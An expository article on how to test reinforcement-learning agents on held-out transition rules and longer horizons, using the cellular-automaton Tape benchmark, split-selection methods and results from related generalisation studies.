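# Testing reinforcement-learning agents on held-out transition rules and longer horizons

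## Environments that share an interface but follow different rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The simplest way to test a trained agent is in the environment it trained in. A harder test keeps what the agent can see and do the same but changes the rules for how the environment responds. Another keeps the rules and makes the episodes longer. Researchers can use these harder tests to find out whether the agent learned a way of acting that works under other conditions, or only habits that fit its training conditions.

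The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and a *transition rule* (the dynamics) determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a numerical *reward*. The agent's *policy* is a function, now usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and the *horizon*, H, is the maximum number of steps in it.

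Learning means adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward per episode. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity to maximise as the expected return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation is taken over starting states, the policy's random choices and any randomness in the transition rule. J therefore depends on both the policy and the environment, and changing the transition rule can give the same policy a different J, perhaps a much lower one.

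For a long time that dependence got little attention. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) described the common practice of training and testing on one fixed environment, which measures little beyond how well an algorithm masters that environment. Researchers who did study generalisation used different tasks and protocols, so their results were hard to compare. Packer and colleagues responded with six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, in which physical parameters could differ between training and test while goals and rewards stayed the same. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasted reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where separate training and test sets are standard. Much reinforcement-learning research still used Atari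 games and the MuJoCo physics simulator, and tested each policy on the same environment it had trained on. Such policies did badly on slightly altered versions, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting conditions was new. Kirk and colleagues wanted held-out environments to become the normal test throughout reinforcement learning, with the old practice as a special case.

### A context picks the rule

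Testing an agent in new environments requires a way to describe a family of environments. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced a Markov decision process whose dynamics and rewards depend on a fixed, hidden parameter called the *context*. Their example was a website whose visitors respond differently according to age, location or device. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the full state (s, c) combines the ordinary state s with the context c. Each episode starts with a draw of c, and the transition function assigns zero probability to any change in c.

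In a video game with randomly generated levels, the context c is the seed that produces the level. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a grid world in which c is a wind that pushes the agent toward one wall after each move. An experimenter can give c to the agent as an extra input. If the experimenter withholds it, the problem becomes partly observable, and the agent can learn about the wind only from where its moves take it. Either way, a split divides the possible contexts into training and test sets.

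A context can alter the transition rule, the reward, the starting states or the way the environment looks. Most benchmarks vary several of these at once. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 19 varied the dynamics, and just one varied the dynamics alone. This matters because an agent's performance can fall for reasons unrelated to new rules. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models (learned predictors of the next state) in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms, where the rules of motion were the same. Prediction error still rose when the input was the agent's global position, since the new rooms had coordinates outside the training range, but it stayed much steadier when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. If the rules of motion had changed too, it would have been hard to tell which change caused the error.

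Changing a rule can be drastic even when everything else stays fixed. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compare it to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way, in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. In some of their environments, a hidden switch reverses the effect of every motor command. No policy without memory does well in both positions of the switch, and a compromise between the two correct policies can be useless in either.

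### The Tape environment

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) is designed to vary only the transition rule. The state is a ring of L cells, each 0 or 1, with L = 32 by default. At each step the agent chooses one cell to flip, and then all cells update at once according to an elementary cellular automaton, a rule that computes each cell's new value from the current values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Three binary cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named after the number its eight outputs form in binary. For example, rule 30 maps 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000 to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and 00011110 is 30 in binary.

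The goal is a tape of all zeros. Reward rises as the share of wrong cells falls, with an optional bonus for reaching the goal exactly. The agent observes L + 1 numbers, which are the L cells of the tape and a clock, t/H, that gives the fraction of the horizon already gone. It does not observe the rule number. An episode ends when the tape reaches the goal or after H steps (32 by default).

One step worked by hand, on a ring of eight cells under rule 30, shows the difficulty the agent faces. The tape starts with two 1s, and the agent makes the obvious move of flipping one of them to 0.

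| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape at the start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the agent flips cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern (left, self, right) | 010 | 100 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 001 |
| Next tape under rule 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The patterns come from the tape after the agent's flip, so the move affects the update immediately. Cell 8 becomes 1 because cell 1 is its right-hand neighbour on the ring. Although the agent removed a 1, the number of wrong cells rose from two to three during the step.

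The same tape and the same flip have quite different results under other rules. Rule 4 gives a 1 only for the pattern 010, so the lone 1 in cell 1 survives, no other 1s appear, and flipping cell 1 on the next step wins the episode. Rule 0 gives 0 for every pattern, so the agent wins immediately whatever it does. A policy given the rule could plan for each case, but an agent can't tell from the starting tape which rule applies.

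### The two splits

In a *holdout-rule split*, the experimenter divides the available transition rules (the rule pool) into a training set and a test set that share no rules. The observations, actions and goal are the same in both. On Tape, each training episode draws one rule at random from the training set and uses it throughout. Test episodes use only rules from the test set.

In a *holdout-length split* the training and test lengths differ. Pan trains with a horizon of 32 and tests with 64, which doubles the time allowed, though other studies lengthen the task itself. The two splits can be crossed, and Pan reports results for all four combinations:

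| | H = 32, as in training | H = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Training rules | In-distribution (ID) test | Only the length is new |
| Held-out rules | Only the rule is new | Rule and length are both new |

Comparing the two entries in a column isolates the effect of the rule, and comparing the two in a row isolates the effect of the length. Comparing entries on a diagonal mixes the two effects.

Pan introduced the names "holdout-rule" and "holdout-length" for this benchmark in 2026, but Packer and colleagues had already tested agents on altered dynamics in 2018. The idea also applies to models that aren't agents. *Beyond Memorization* describes neural networks that train on sequences from one set of cellular-automaton rules and then have to infer and apply rules from another.

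Held-out contexts can resemble the training contexts. In Procgen, a suite of generated arcade games, researchers commonly train agents on 200 levels and test them on the full distribution those levels came from, so the test levels are new to the agent but similar to those it trained on. Packer and colleagues also tested extrapolation by training agents on one version of each task and testing them on another. They drew the first version's physical parameters from ranges around the default values, and the second's from intervals on either side of those ranges. Benad and colleagues use both kinds of test, with 20 contexts for training, 20 for interpolation and 20 for extrapolation, and no context in more than one set.

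With 256 rules the distinction is less clear, since rule 31 is not "further out" than rule 30 in any useful sense. Splitting the pool at random produces test rules that are new but typical of the pool, while choosing them deliberately can produce test rules that behave unlike the training rules. Pan tries both kinds of split and calls the test out-of-distribution (OOD) in either case. From here on, OOD describes any test on rules or lengths that differ from those used in training.

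The *ID–OOD gap* is the score on the training rules or lengths minus the score on the held-out ones. Kirk and colleagues define it using expected return, averaged over the contexts in each set. For Tape, the most direct score is strict success, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal tape with no wrong cell. An agent with 30% strict success on the training rules and 20% on the held-out rules would have a gap of 10 percentage points.

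The ID score in that subtraction also tests generalisation, but of a milder kind. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments. A tape of 32 cells has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible states, and Pan's agents train for 200,000 steps, so they can have seen at most about one tape in 21,000. An agent therefore faces mostly unfamiliar tapes even on the training rules. The gap is meant to measure the additional effect of changing the rule.

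The gap between training and test scores is an imperfect measure of generalization. An agent that fails everywhere has no gap, and a gap can also appear because the held-out rules are harder for any agent, however it was trained. Kirk and colleagues therefore put the test score first and treat the gap as a supplement. They add that someone about to deploy an agent in a new setting might reasonably prefer a lower-scoring agent with a small gap, because its training score is a better guide to how it will behave there.

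### Testing with and without adaptation

Experimenters also have to decide how much the agent may learn after it meets a new context. *Zero-shot* testing, the strict option, allows no training on the test contexts and no data from them in advance. As Kirk and colleagues define it, the policy may still have a memory and adjust to what it observes, but only within the single episode that counts. In Benad and colleagues' agents, for example, the learned weights stay fixed during the test, while one part of the network summarizes the context for the rest from a sliding window of recent transitions.

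Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to learn new tasks quickly, often allows more than one episode per task. In Beck and colleagues' scheme, the first K episodes on a new task can be free practice, and only later ones count toward the score; if K = 0, everything counts from the first step. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different measure, the total return over the first k attempts, so early mistakes lower the score. An agent that explores boldly and then performs well could look excellent when early episodes are free practice but mediocre when they count.

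It is debatable whether agents should be expected to succeed zero-shot under a new transition rule. Mesbah and Wu treat direct reuse of old knowledge as the most favourable case, where the rules have stayed the same, and suggest that reuse may not be enough once the rules change. Pan's agents also differ in how much information they have about the new rule. PEARL-DQN bases its choices partly on a short window of transitions made under the current rule. The plain DQN agent receives only the current tape and the clock, so it has no record of how its earlier flips turned out.

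## Choosing which rules to hold out

The experimenter first lists the rule pool for a holdout-rule split. This takes no work on Tape, because elementary cellular automata are already numbered from 0 to 255 and the pool can be any subset of them. A physics simulator has a continuous pool, because every pole length between 0.25 and 0.75 gives a slightly different transition rule. For invented puzzles, someone has to write the rules first.

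Such a list can contain the same rule twice under different names. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in a suite of grid puzzles, where an agent draws a path from a start to a goal and hidden rules determine which paths count as solutions. Software generates most of the rules and checks them. Two independently written versions of a rule must accept the same paths on a set of test boards. Removing the rule must make more paths valid, since otherwise it does nothing. A novelty check compares each candidate with the rules in the archive. Five of 42 candidates failed, most often because models could not learn them, so the pool is slightly biased toward learnable rules.

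### The unit to hold out

On Tape, a tester could hold out starting tapes, single rules or every rule of some kind from training. Holding out only starting tapes would leave every rule in the training set, so the test would contain no new dynamics. Few benchmarks of this sort hold out rules. Of the seven related benchmarks that Ning and colleagues compare with their own, five report no training experiment, one splits by game and one splits by puzzle instance.

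*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) holds out both whole families of problems and individual instances within a family. The problems are mathematical planning tasks, such as managing a shop's stock, which a language-model agent handles through software tools. A family is a type of problem, and an instance is one set of numbers for it, such as the demand for each product and the storage limit. The agent trains on three families. It then faces new instances of those three, which change the numbers but not the form of the transition rule, and eight families absent from training. Some of the eight also differ in how decisions or observations are structured, so a low score on those could have causes other than the new rule.

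An experimenter can choose what to hold out only if the environment lets them control it. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that generate everything from a random seed, because a new seed changes many things at once, which limits how precise an experiment can be. They recommend combining random generation with factors that the experimenter controls directly.

### Random draws and held-out ranges

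The simplest way to select test rules is to draw them at random. Rules drawn this way are typical of the pool on average, but a single draw can be unrepresentative, especially when the test set is small. Pan therefore tries five alternative splits of Tape, three of them random.

If a rule depends on a number, the experimenter can hold out a range of values for that number. Packer and colleagues did this with their six control tasks. Each task had a Deterministic version, with every parameter at its default, and a Random version, which drew new parameters from a range around the defaults at every reset.

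| Task | Aim | Default values, with the range in the Random version |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | Push force 10 (5–15); pole length 0.5 (0.25–0.75); pole mass 0.1 (0.05–0.5) |
| MountainCar | Drive a car up a hill | Push force 0.001 (0.0005–0.005); car mass 0.0025 (0.001–0.005) |
| Acrobot | Swing a two-link pendulum above a bar | Link length, mass and moment of inertia, each 1 (0.75–1.25) |
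| Pendulum | Hold a pendulum upright | Length and mass, each 1 (0.75–1.25) |
| HalfCheetah | Walk on two legs | Power 0.90 (0.70–1.10); torso density 1000 (750–1250); joint friction 0.8 (0.5–1.1) |
| Hopper | Move on one leg | Power 0.75 (0.60–0.90); density and friction as for HalfCheetah |

A third version, Extreme, drew every parameter from the intervals on either side of its Random range. For the pendulum's length, these were 0.5–0.75 and 1.25–1.5. An Extreme pendulum therefore always had both an unusual length and an unusual mass. On a plot of length against mass, where the whole region has area 1, the Random version covers a central square of area 0.25, and the Extreme version covers four corner squares with the same total area. Neither version samples the remaining half, where one parameter is unusual and the other is ordinary.

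Packer and colleagues trained and tested agents on all nine pairings of the three versions. *Interpolation* was the success rate when an agent trained and tested on Random. *Extrapolation* was the geometric mean of three success rates: Deterministic to Random, Deterministic to Extreme, and Random to Extreme. They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes where the agent does worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt to the current environment. These are average success rates over the six tasks, in percent. The RL² agents used a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and the others used a plain feed-forward one:

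| Algorithm | Deterministic | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Their main conclusion was that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, although EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO in every column. The other specialised agents did badly even on the unchanged tasks, so their low scores elsewhere reflect failed training more than poor generalisation. The recurrent network may also have hurt RL², since plain PPO scored only 26.5% on the unchanged tasks when it used one.

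The size of the drop from one column to the next also depends on the ranges. Packer and colleagues chose them by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in Random and fail in Extreme. Wider ranges would presumably have given larger drops. The comparison between algorithms is more informative because they all faced the same ranges.

### Balancing kinds of rule

Random selection can miss rare kinds of task. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) found this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, which used XLand, a simulated 3D world where players move objects to meet goals. They measured how competitive each game was (how often one player's reward excluded another's) and how balanced it was between the players. None of 1,000 randomly generated games had extreme values on these measures. For the evaluation set, they therefore divided the range of both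 measures into buckets and took an equal number of games from each bucket, a method called *stratified selection*. An average over such a set gives rare kinds of game as much weight as common ones, so it does not predict the score on randomly generated games.

A stratified split of Tape would put the same mix of rule types into training and test. Pan sorts rules into three types by running each one briefly from random tapes and measuring two quantities. *Activity* is the average share of cells that change in one step. *Entropy* measures how evenly the cells are split between 0s and 1s, and is zero if all cells are the same and highest if half are 1s. A rule is stable if its activity is below 0.06 and its entropy is below 0.25, and chaotic if its activity is above 0.22 and its entropy is above 0.55. Pan calls all other rules periodic.

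These names describe the rules' behavior only loosely. Rule 204 copies every cell unchanged, so the tape changes only when the agent flips a cell. Its activity is zero, but a random tape stays about half 1s, so its entropy is too high for "stable" and Pan lists the rule as periodic. Rule 51 flips every cell, so the tape returns to its original state every two steps. It still counts as chaotic under the thresholds, because its activity and entropy are both high. A split that balanced the three types would balance activity and entropy, but it could still put most of the easily predictable "chaotic" rules on one side. Pan's split does not balance the types, and 22 of its 30 test rules are chaotic.

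### Spreading the choice over a feature space

Pan's main split uses *farthest-point sampling*. Each rule becomes a point whose coordinates summarise its density (the share of 1s), entropy and activity over short runs. The algorithm starts with one rule. It then measures how far each remaining rule is from its nearest chosen rule, adds the farthest one, and repeats until it has enough rules.

An example with six invented rules shows which rules this selection method favours. Rules A to D have similar activity and entropy. Rule E leaves the tape blank and unchanging, and rule F changes every cell at every step. The selection starts from A and uses straight-line distances.

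| Rule | Activity | Entropy | Distance to A | Distance to the nearer of A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | Chosen | Chosen |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.98 | Chosen |
| F | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

E is farthest from A, so it is chosen next. F is then farthest from both, which completes the set of A, E and F. Starting from any of the other five rules also gives a set that includes E and F. A random draw of three rules would include both outliers only one time in five (4 of the 20 possible sets). Only one of the three chosen rules comes from the cluster, which contains two thirds of the pool.

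The same algorithm and the same six points can produce very different tests, depending on which side of the split gets the chosen rules. If they form the test set, the test is mostly extrapolation, because the agent trains on B, C and D, which are nearly alike, and then faces two rules unlike anything in training. If they form the training set, the test is mostly interpolation, because the agent has already practised on the outliers and each test rule is within 0.14 of A.

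Farthest-point sampling spreads the selection evenly only over the properties the experimenter chose to measure. Density and entropy overlap heavily, since the share of 1s on a tape determines its entropy. None of the three features describes how the 1s are arranged, so rule 51 can lie close to a rule whose tapes are hard to predict. Rescaling a feature also changes the distances between rules and can change which ones are selected.

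### Holding out games from a generator

In the examples so far, the experimenter could divide the pool before training, but XLand's pool is too large for that. A goal in XLand combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow cube. With about 200 conditions to choose from, and goals made of three alternatives with three conditions each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

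Stooke and colleagues first created a set of unique games to reserve for evaluation and split it between test and validation. They did the same with worlds, the layouts of terrain and objects. A generator produced training games while the agents were learning, and the system rejected any that matched a reserved game. Recoloured copies counted as matches, since swapping yellow and purple throughout a game does not make it a new challenge. Mirror-image rules raise a similar problem on Tape. A separate filter screened the training worlds. The researchers then paired reserved worlds with reserved games at random. The test set had 1,678 of these pairs, each played with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks.

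The filter rejected only training games that matched a test game, so a training game could still differ from a test game by a single condition. Stooke and colleagues were stricter with validation games, which they kept a minimum distance from the test games. They measured the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations that satisfy one goal but not the other.

XLand's physics and controls never change, so this procedure holds out only goals and worlds. It would work equally well for transition rules, as long as the experimenter can tell when two rules are the same.

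Ning and colleagues hold out rules in the puzzle suite Witness, using 22 games for training, 8 for validation and 17 for testing. Eight of the training games each use one basic rule from a commercial video game, also called *The Witness*, and software generated the other 14. Four validation games combine basic rules from training in new ways, and the other four use basic rules that never occur in training. The test games have newly generated rules, and the researchers keep them private.

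Splitting the validation games this way separates the ability to recombine known parts and rules, which Kirk and colleagues call systematicity, from the ability to cope with new parts. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, a language model with 27 billion parameters started near zero on the games with new basic rules and did better on the new combinations, but the two scores were similar by the end of training. So training helped with more than recombining trained rules, at least on these eight games. The model may have met the video game's rules in its original training text, so "held out" here means only that a rule was absent from the reinforcement learning.

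### Validation rules and training draws

If an experimenter uses scores on the test rules to choose the learning rate, the network size or when to stop training, the final test score will tend to be too high. Pan evaluates the agents every 10,000 steps, which gives 20 chances per run to pick a lucky result. Pan avoids this by always averaging the last three evaluations.

Packer and colleagues chose their settings by success on the version of the task used for training. This keeps the test rules out of the choice, but it can favour settings that fit the training rules too closely. Separate validation rules reduce that risk but leave fewer rules for training and testing. Ning and colleagues used scores on the eight validation games to choose which saved copy of their model to test, so those scores are somewhat too high. The 17 private games give a less biased measurement.

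The experimenter should freeze the split before training starts, so that nobody can later move an awkward rule across it. Pan's selection procedure is deterministic, and the code release records the resulting lists. Ning and colleagues can generate new private games if the old ones leak.

During training, Tape draws a rule at random at each reset, with equal probability for every training rule. Episodes last at most 32 steps, so a full run allows at least 6,250 of them, and a training set of 100 rules would give the agent an average of at least 62 episodes per rule. Ning and colleagues instead schedule eight episodes of every training game in each of 30 rounds, so every game gets the same number of episodes. In their RL² experiments, Packer and colleagues kept the environment the same for two episodes in a row so that the agent could use in the second what it had learned in the first.

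### Checking that only the rule changes

Finally, training and test should differ only in the rule. The goal is the easiest part to check. Tape's goal never changes, and Packer and colleagues' walking robots always have to cover 20 metres.

Reward can change even when the goal does not. A walking robot's reward includes a cost for energy, so a heavier torso can lower the reward for the same walk. Packer and colleagues therefore reported the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal. Shen and colleagues kept a graded score but put every instance on a common scale:

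score = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here u is the agent's result, u₀ is the result of a fixed default policy, and u* is the best possible result for someone who knows all the hidden numbers. If the default policy earns 100 in one shop and the best possible plan earns 300, an agent that earns 200 scores 0.5. In a larger shop, where the default earns 1,000 and the best plan earns 5,000, the agent would need to earn 3,000 for the same score. A weakness of the scale is that an agent that has to discover the hidden numbers may be unable to reach u*, and the shortfall can differ between problems.

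The interface should have the same format and meaning in both sets. Ning and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the interface by replacing a text picture of the puzzle board with a raw grid of pixel values. On a scale that compares a model's efficiency with that of human players, the language model Opus-4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while the newer Opus-5 fell only from 30.6 to 30.3. A split that changed the interface along with the rules could therefore produce a large gap for one model and none for another, even if both coped equally well with the rules.

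Starting states should come from the same distribution too. Mesbah and Wu's four-room experiment showed that unfamiliar positions alone can raise prediction error. On Tape, the experimenter can use exactly the same starting tapes for both sets of rules. The tapes will still differ after the first step, since rule 0 clears the tape at once, while rule 204 preserves whatever the agent leaves there. An agent under a new rule may therefore meet kinds of tape that were rare in its training, whatever the starting tapes.

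## How new a held-out rule is

A holdout-rule split ensures that no rule number is in both the training set and the test set, but the test rules may not require anything new. Two rule numbers can refer to the same task with left and right swapped on the tape, and two rules that do differ can still share most of their parts.

### Mirror images

Reading a tape from right to left turns one elementary rule into another. Rule 30 gives 0 for the pattern 110 and 1 for 011, so its mirror image gives 1 for 110 and 0 for 011. The outputs for 100 and 001 also swap. The other four patterns read the same in both directions, so they keep their outputs.

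| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 86, its mirror image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On Tape, these two rules pose the same task. If flipping cell 5 and then cell 12 clears a tape under rule 30, then flipping cell 28 and then cell 21 clears the reversed tape under rule 86, because reversing the 32-cell tape moves cell i to position 33 − i. A tape of all zeros is unchanged by reversal, and a random starting tape is as likely as its reversal, so the best achievable success rate is the same under both rules.

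A rule is its own mirror image if it gives the same output for 110 as for 011, and the same output for 100 as for 001. That leaves six free choices instead of eight, so 2⁶ = 64 rules are their own mirror images. The other 192 rules form 96 mirror-image pairs. Counting each pair once gives 64 + 96 = 160 distinct tasks.

Mathematicians often also treat two rules as equivalent if swapping 0s and 1s turns one into the other, which cuts the 256 rules to 88. That doesn't work on Tape, because the swap would change the goal from all zeros to all ones. For example, rule 0 clears every tape in one step, but its counterpart, rule 255, fills the tape with 1s at every step, so the agent can never reach the goal.

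Even among the 160, a few tasks are nearly the same. Rule 204 leaves the tape unchanged, so an agent can win by flipping any 1 at each step. Under rule 170, every cell copies its right-hand neighbour, which moves the whole pattern one cell to the left at each step. The same policy wins in the same number of steps, so an agent that had learned it under rule 204 would not need to learn anything new for rule 170.

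### How many mirror images end up in training

Pan's test set has 30 rules. Suppose an experimenter draws 30 at random and trains on the other 226. A test rule has a separate mirror image with probability 192/256. That mirror image is equally likely to be any of the 255 remaining rules, and 226 of those are in training. The expected number of test rules with a mirror image in training is

30 × (192/256) × (226/255) ≈ 19.9

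or about two thirds of the test set. Another 2.6 or so have their mirror image in the test set with them, and the remaining 7.5 are their own mirror images.

Farthest-point sampling probably separates even more of the mirror-image pairs. Reversing a tape doesn't change its share of 1s, its entropy or its activity, so a rule and its mirror image have the same position in Pan's feature space, apart from sampling noise. Once the algorithm has chosen one of them, the other is at almost zero distance from the chosen set, so it becomes one of the last candidates to be picked. The two then end up on opposite sides of the split, whichever side gets the chosen rules. This is an inference from the method, and a short script could check it against the released lists of rules.

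Whether the overlap helps depends on the agent. It makes no difference to a planner that simulates the true rule, because the planner doesn't learn from training rules. An ordinary fully connected network treats cell 5 and cell 28 as unrelated inputs, so training under rule 30 doesn't automatically produce the reversed policy that rule 86 needs. Pan's DQN + RAD agent trains on copies of its observations altered by random shifts and bit flips, but neither alteration reverses a tape. An agent that had the right policy for rule 86 would still have to recognise that rule 86 was in force.

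The overlap becomes serious if the designer builds reversal into the agent, either through the network's structure or by adding reversed copies of the training data. Reversing the tape, the action and the next tape turns every transition under rule 30 into a correct transition under rule 86. The agent would then have effectively trained on about 20 of the 30 test rules. To prevent this, an experimenter can put both rules of each pair in the same set, either training or test, much as the XLand filter counted recoloured games as matches.

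Deliberately splitting mirror-image pairs between training and testing also helps separate novelty from difficulty. Rules 30 and 86 are equally hard, so if an agent trains on one and scores lower on the other, difficulty can't be the reason. A test set made only of mirror images of training rules would measure how much lower an agent scores on rules it hasn't practiced, although only for this one kind of novelty.

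### Old parts in a new combination

An elementary rule is a list of eight local transitions, each pairing a pattern with an output. Each of the eight patterns can have output 0 or 1, so only 16 local transitions exist, and every rule uses half of them. Rules z and 255 − z give opposite outputs for every pattern, so together they contain all 16. For example, rule 30 is 00011110 in binary and rule 225 is 11100001. An agent trained on just one such pair has seen every local transition that a test rule could use.

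With 226 training rules, the overlap is much larger. Each local transition belongs to 128 of the 256 rules, so even if all 30 test rules contain it, at least 98 training rules do too. Any two outputs of a test rule occur together in 64 rules, at least 34 of them in training, and any three occur together in 32 rules, at least two of them in training. Eight rules differ from a held-out rule in only one output, and on average about seven of them are training rules (8 × 226/255).

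Similar rules can still behave very differently, though. Rules 0 and 1 differ only in the output for 000. If the agent's flip leaves a single 1 on the tape, rule 0 clears it and the agent wins. Rule 1 instead turns every cell except that one and its two neighbors into a 1, so the agent faces 29 wrong cells. Because both outputs of every pattern are common in training, the agent also can't tell from training alone which output applies in the current episode.

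So most held-out Tape rules are new combinations of familiar parts. The most careful evidence on whether a learning system can use such combinations comes from outside reinforcement learning.

### Four levels of novelty

In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained neural networks to complete puzzles similar to Sudoku. The training was supervised on correct answers, with no actions or episodes. Every puzzle is a 6 × 6 grid in which each row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6 once. Each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule requires each 2 × 3 box to contain all six numbers. Thirty others link two rows or two columns. For instance, row 6 might have to equal row 1 plus 3, wrapping round from 6 to 1. The training set had 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles each.

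A partly filled grid doesn't always reveal which extra rules apply, so Gangloff and Hůla compared three ways of supplying them. One network received only the grid. A second also received a symbolic description, with four symbols for each rule: its type, whether it concerns rows or columns, its position and its numerical offset. A third also received two solved puzzles from the same world and had to work out the rules from them. The first network is a baseline that shows how well a solver can do with the given cells alone.

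The tests had four levels:

| Level | What is new | Example of training | Example of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the puzzle | Rules A, B and C together | A, B and C together |
| L1 | The combination of rules | A + B + C, A + D, B + D | A + B + D |
| L2 | A pairing of rules | A + B, C + D | A + C |
| L3 | A rule | Worlds without rule E | Worlds with rule E |

At L1, the full combination of rules is new, but pairs of those rules may have appeared together in training. For L2, the researchers split the pool of rules into two groups, with the links and similar rules in one and the rest in the other, and removed every training world that mixed the groups.

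L3 is the closest to a holdout-rule split, and Gangloff and Hůla divided it further. They call a held-out rule *supported* if every pair of its components occurs together in some training rule, and *unsupported* if at least one pair never does. For example, a held-out rule might link columns. If training contains other links between columns, the pair "link" and "column" is familiar. If all the training links connect rows, and columns appear only in other kinds of rules, that pair is new and the held-out rule is unsupported.

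These are the percentages of puzzles with all 36 cells correct, averaged over four seeds:

| Information about the rules | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3, supported | L3, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the floor) | 60.5 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 56.7 | 52.1 |
| Symbolic description | 99.2 | 98.5 | 67.6 | 79.0 | 34.6 |
| Two solved examples | 95.2 | 95.4 | 82.3 | 90.8 | 65.0 |

The columns mostly use different test worlds, so it is fairest to compare each score with the floor in the same column. For example, the floor is higher at L1 than at L0, which suggests that the L1 worlds were slightly easier. The two L3 columns, however, use the same held-out rules and test worlds.

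The networks' performance barely dropped on new combinations of trained rules. It dropped a lot on new pairings, especially for the network that read descriptions, which ended up less than five points above the floor. On unsupported rules, that network did worse than one given no information, even though the description it read was correct.

By this standard, holding out 30 Tape rules is mild. If the eight outputs are a rule's components, every pair of them occurs in at least 34 training rules, so every test rule is supported. An experimenter could make the split stricter by holding out all 64 rules that give 1 for both 101 and 010. Each of those two outputs would still occur in 64 training rules, but no training rule would have both. Both patterns are symmetrical, so a rule and its mirror image would always be on the same side of the split. The 64 test rules might still be harder than the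 rest, which would need a separate check.

### Varying the training while the test stays fixed

The L3 results come from an experiment that avoids this difficulty problem. Gangloff and Hůla held out the same five column links and used the same test worlds each time. They varied only how many training worlds contained one of the other ten column links. Each larger selection included the smaller ones.

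| Training worlds with another column link | Floor | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 70.0 |
| 25 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 77.0 |
| 100 | 57.7 | 79.0 | 86.6 |
| 228 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

The test never got easier, so the rise from 34.6% to 79.0% must come from the training. The floor also rose by about five points, so a small part of the gain did not come from reading descriptions. Accuracy on new combinations stayed at about 98% in every row, so testing only L1 would have shown no real difference between the first and last networks.

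The exact shape of the curve is less certain. By the third row, training included all ten of the other column links, yet the description network did no better than in the second row. Its third-row score was 48.0%, but it reached 69.2% in a second draw of the training worlds, which used only two seeds.

The same method worked for new pairings. When no training worlds mixed the two groups of rules, the description network scored 67.6%. With 25 mixed worlds out of 500, it scored 89.2%, and with 100 it scored 96.6% and overtook the network with solved examples. The 25 worlds contained only about a third of the cross-group pairs in the test. If the network had improved only on those pairs, it would have scored roughly 78%, so training on some mixed worlds seems to have also helped with pairs that weren't in the training worlds.

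### Why a correct description can hurt

Gangloff and Hůla think the network comes to rely too heavily on the description. If it always receives a correct description in training, it never has to infer rules from the grid, so it has no other skill to use when a description contains an unfamiliar combination.

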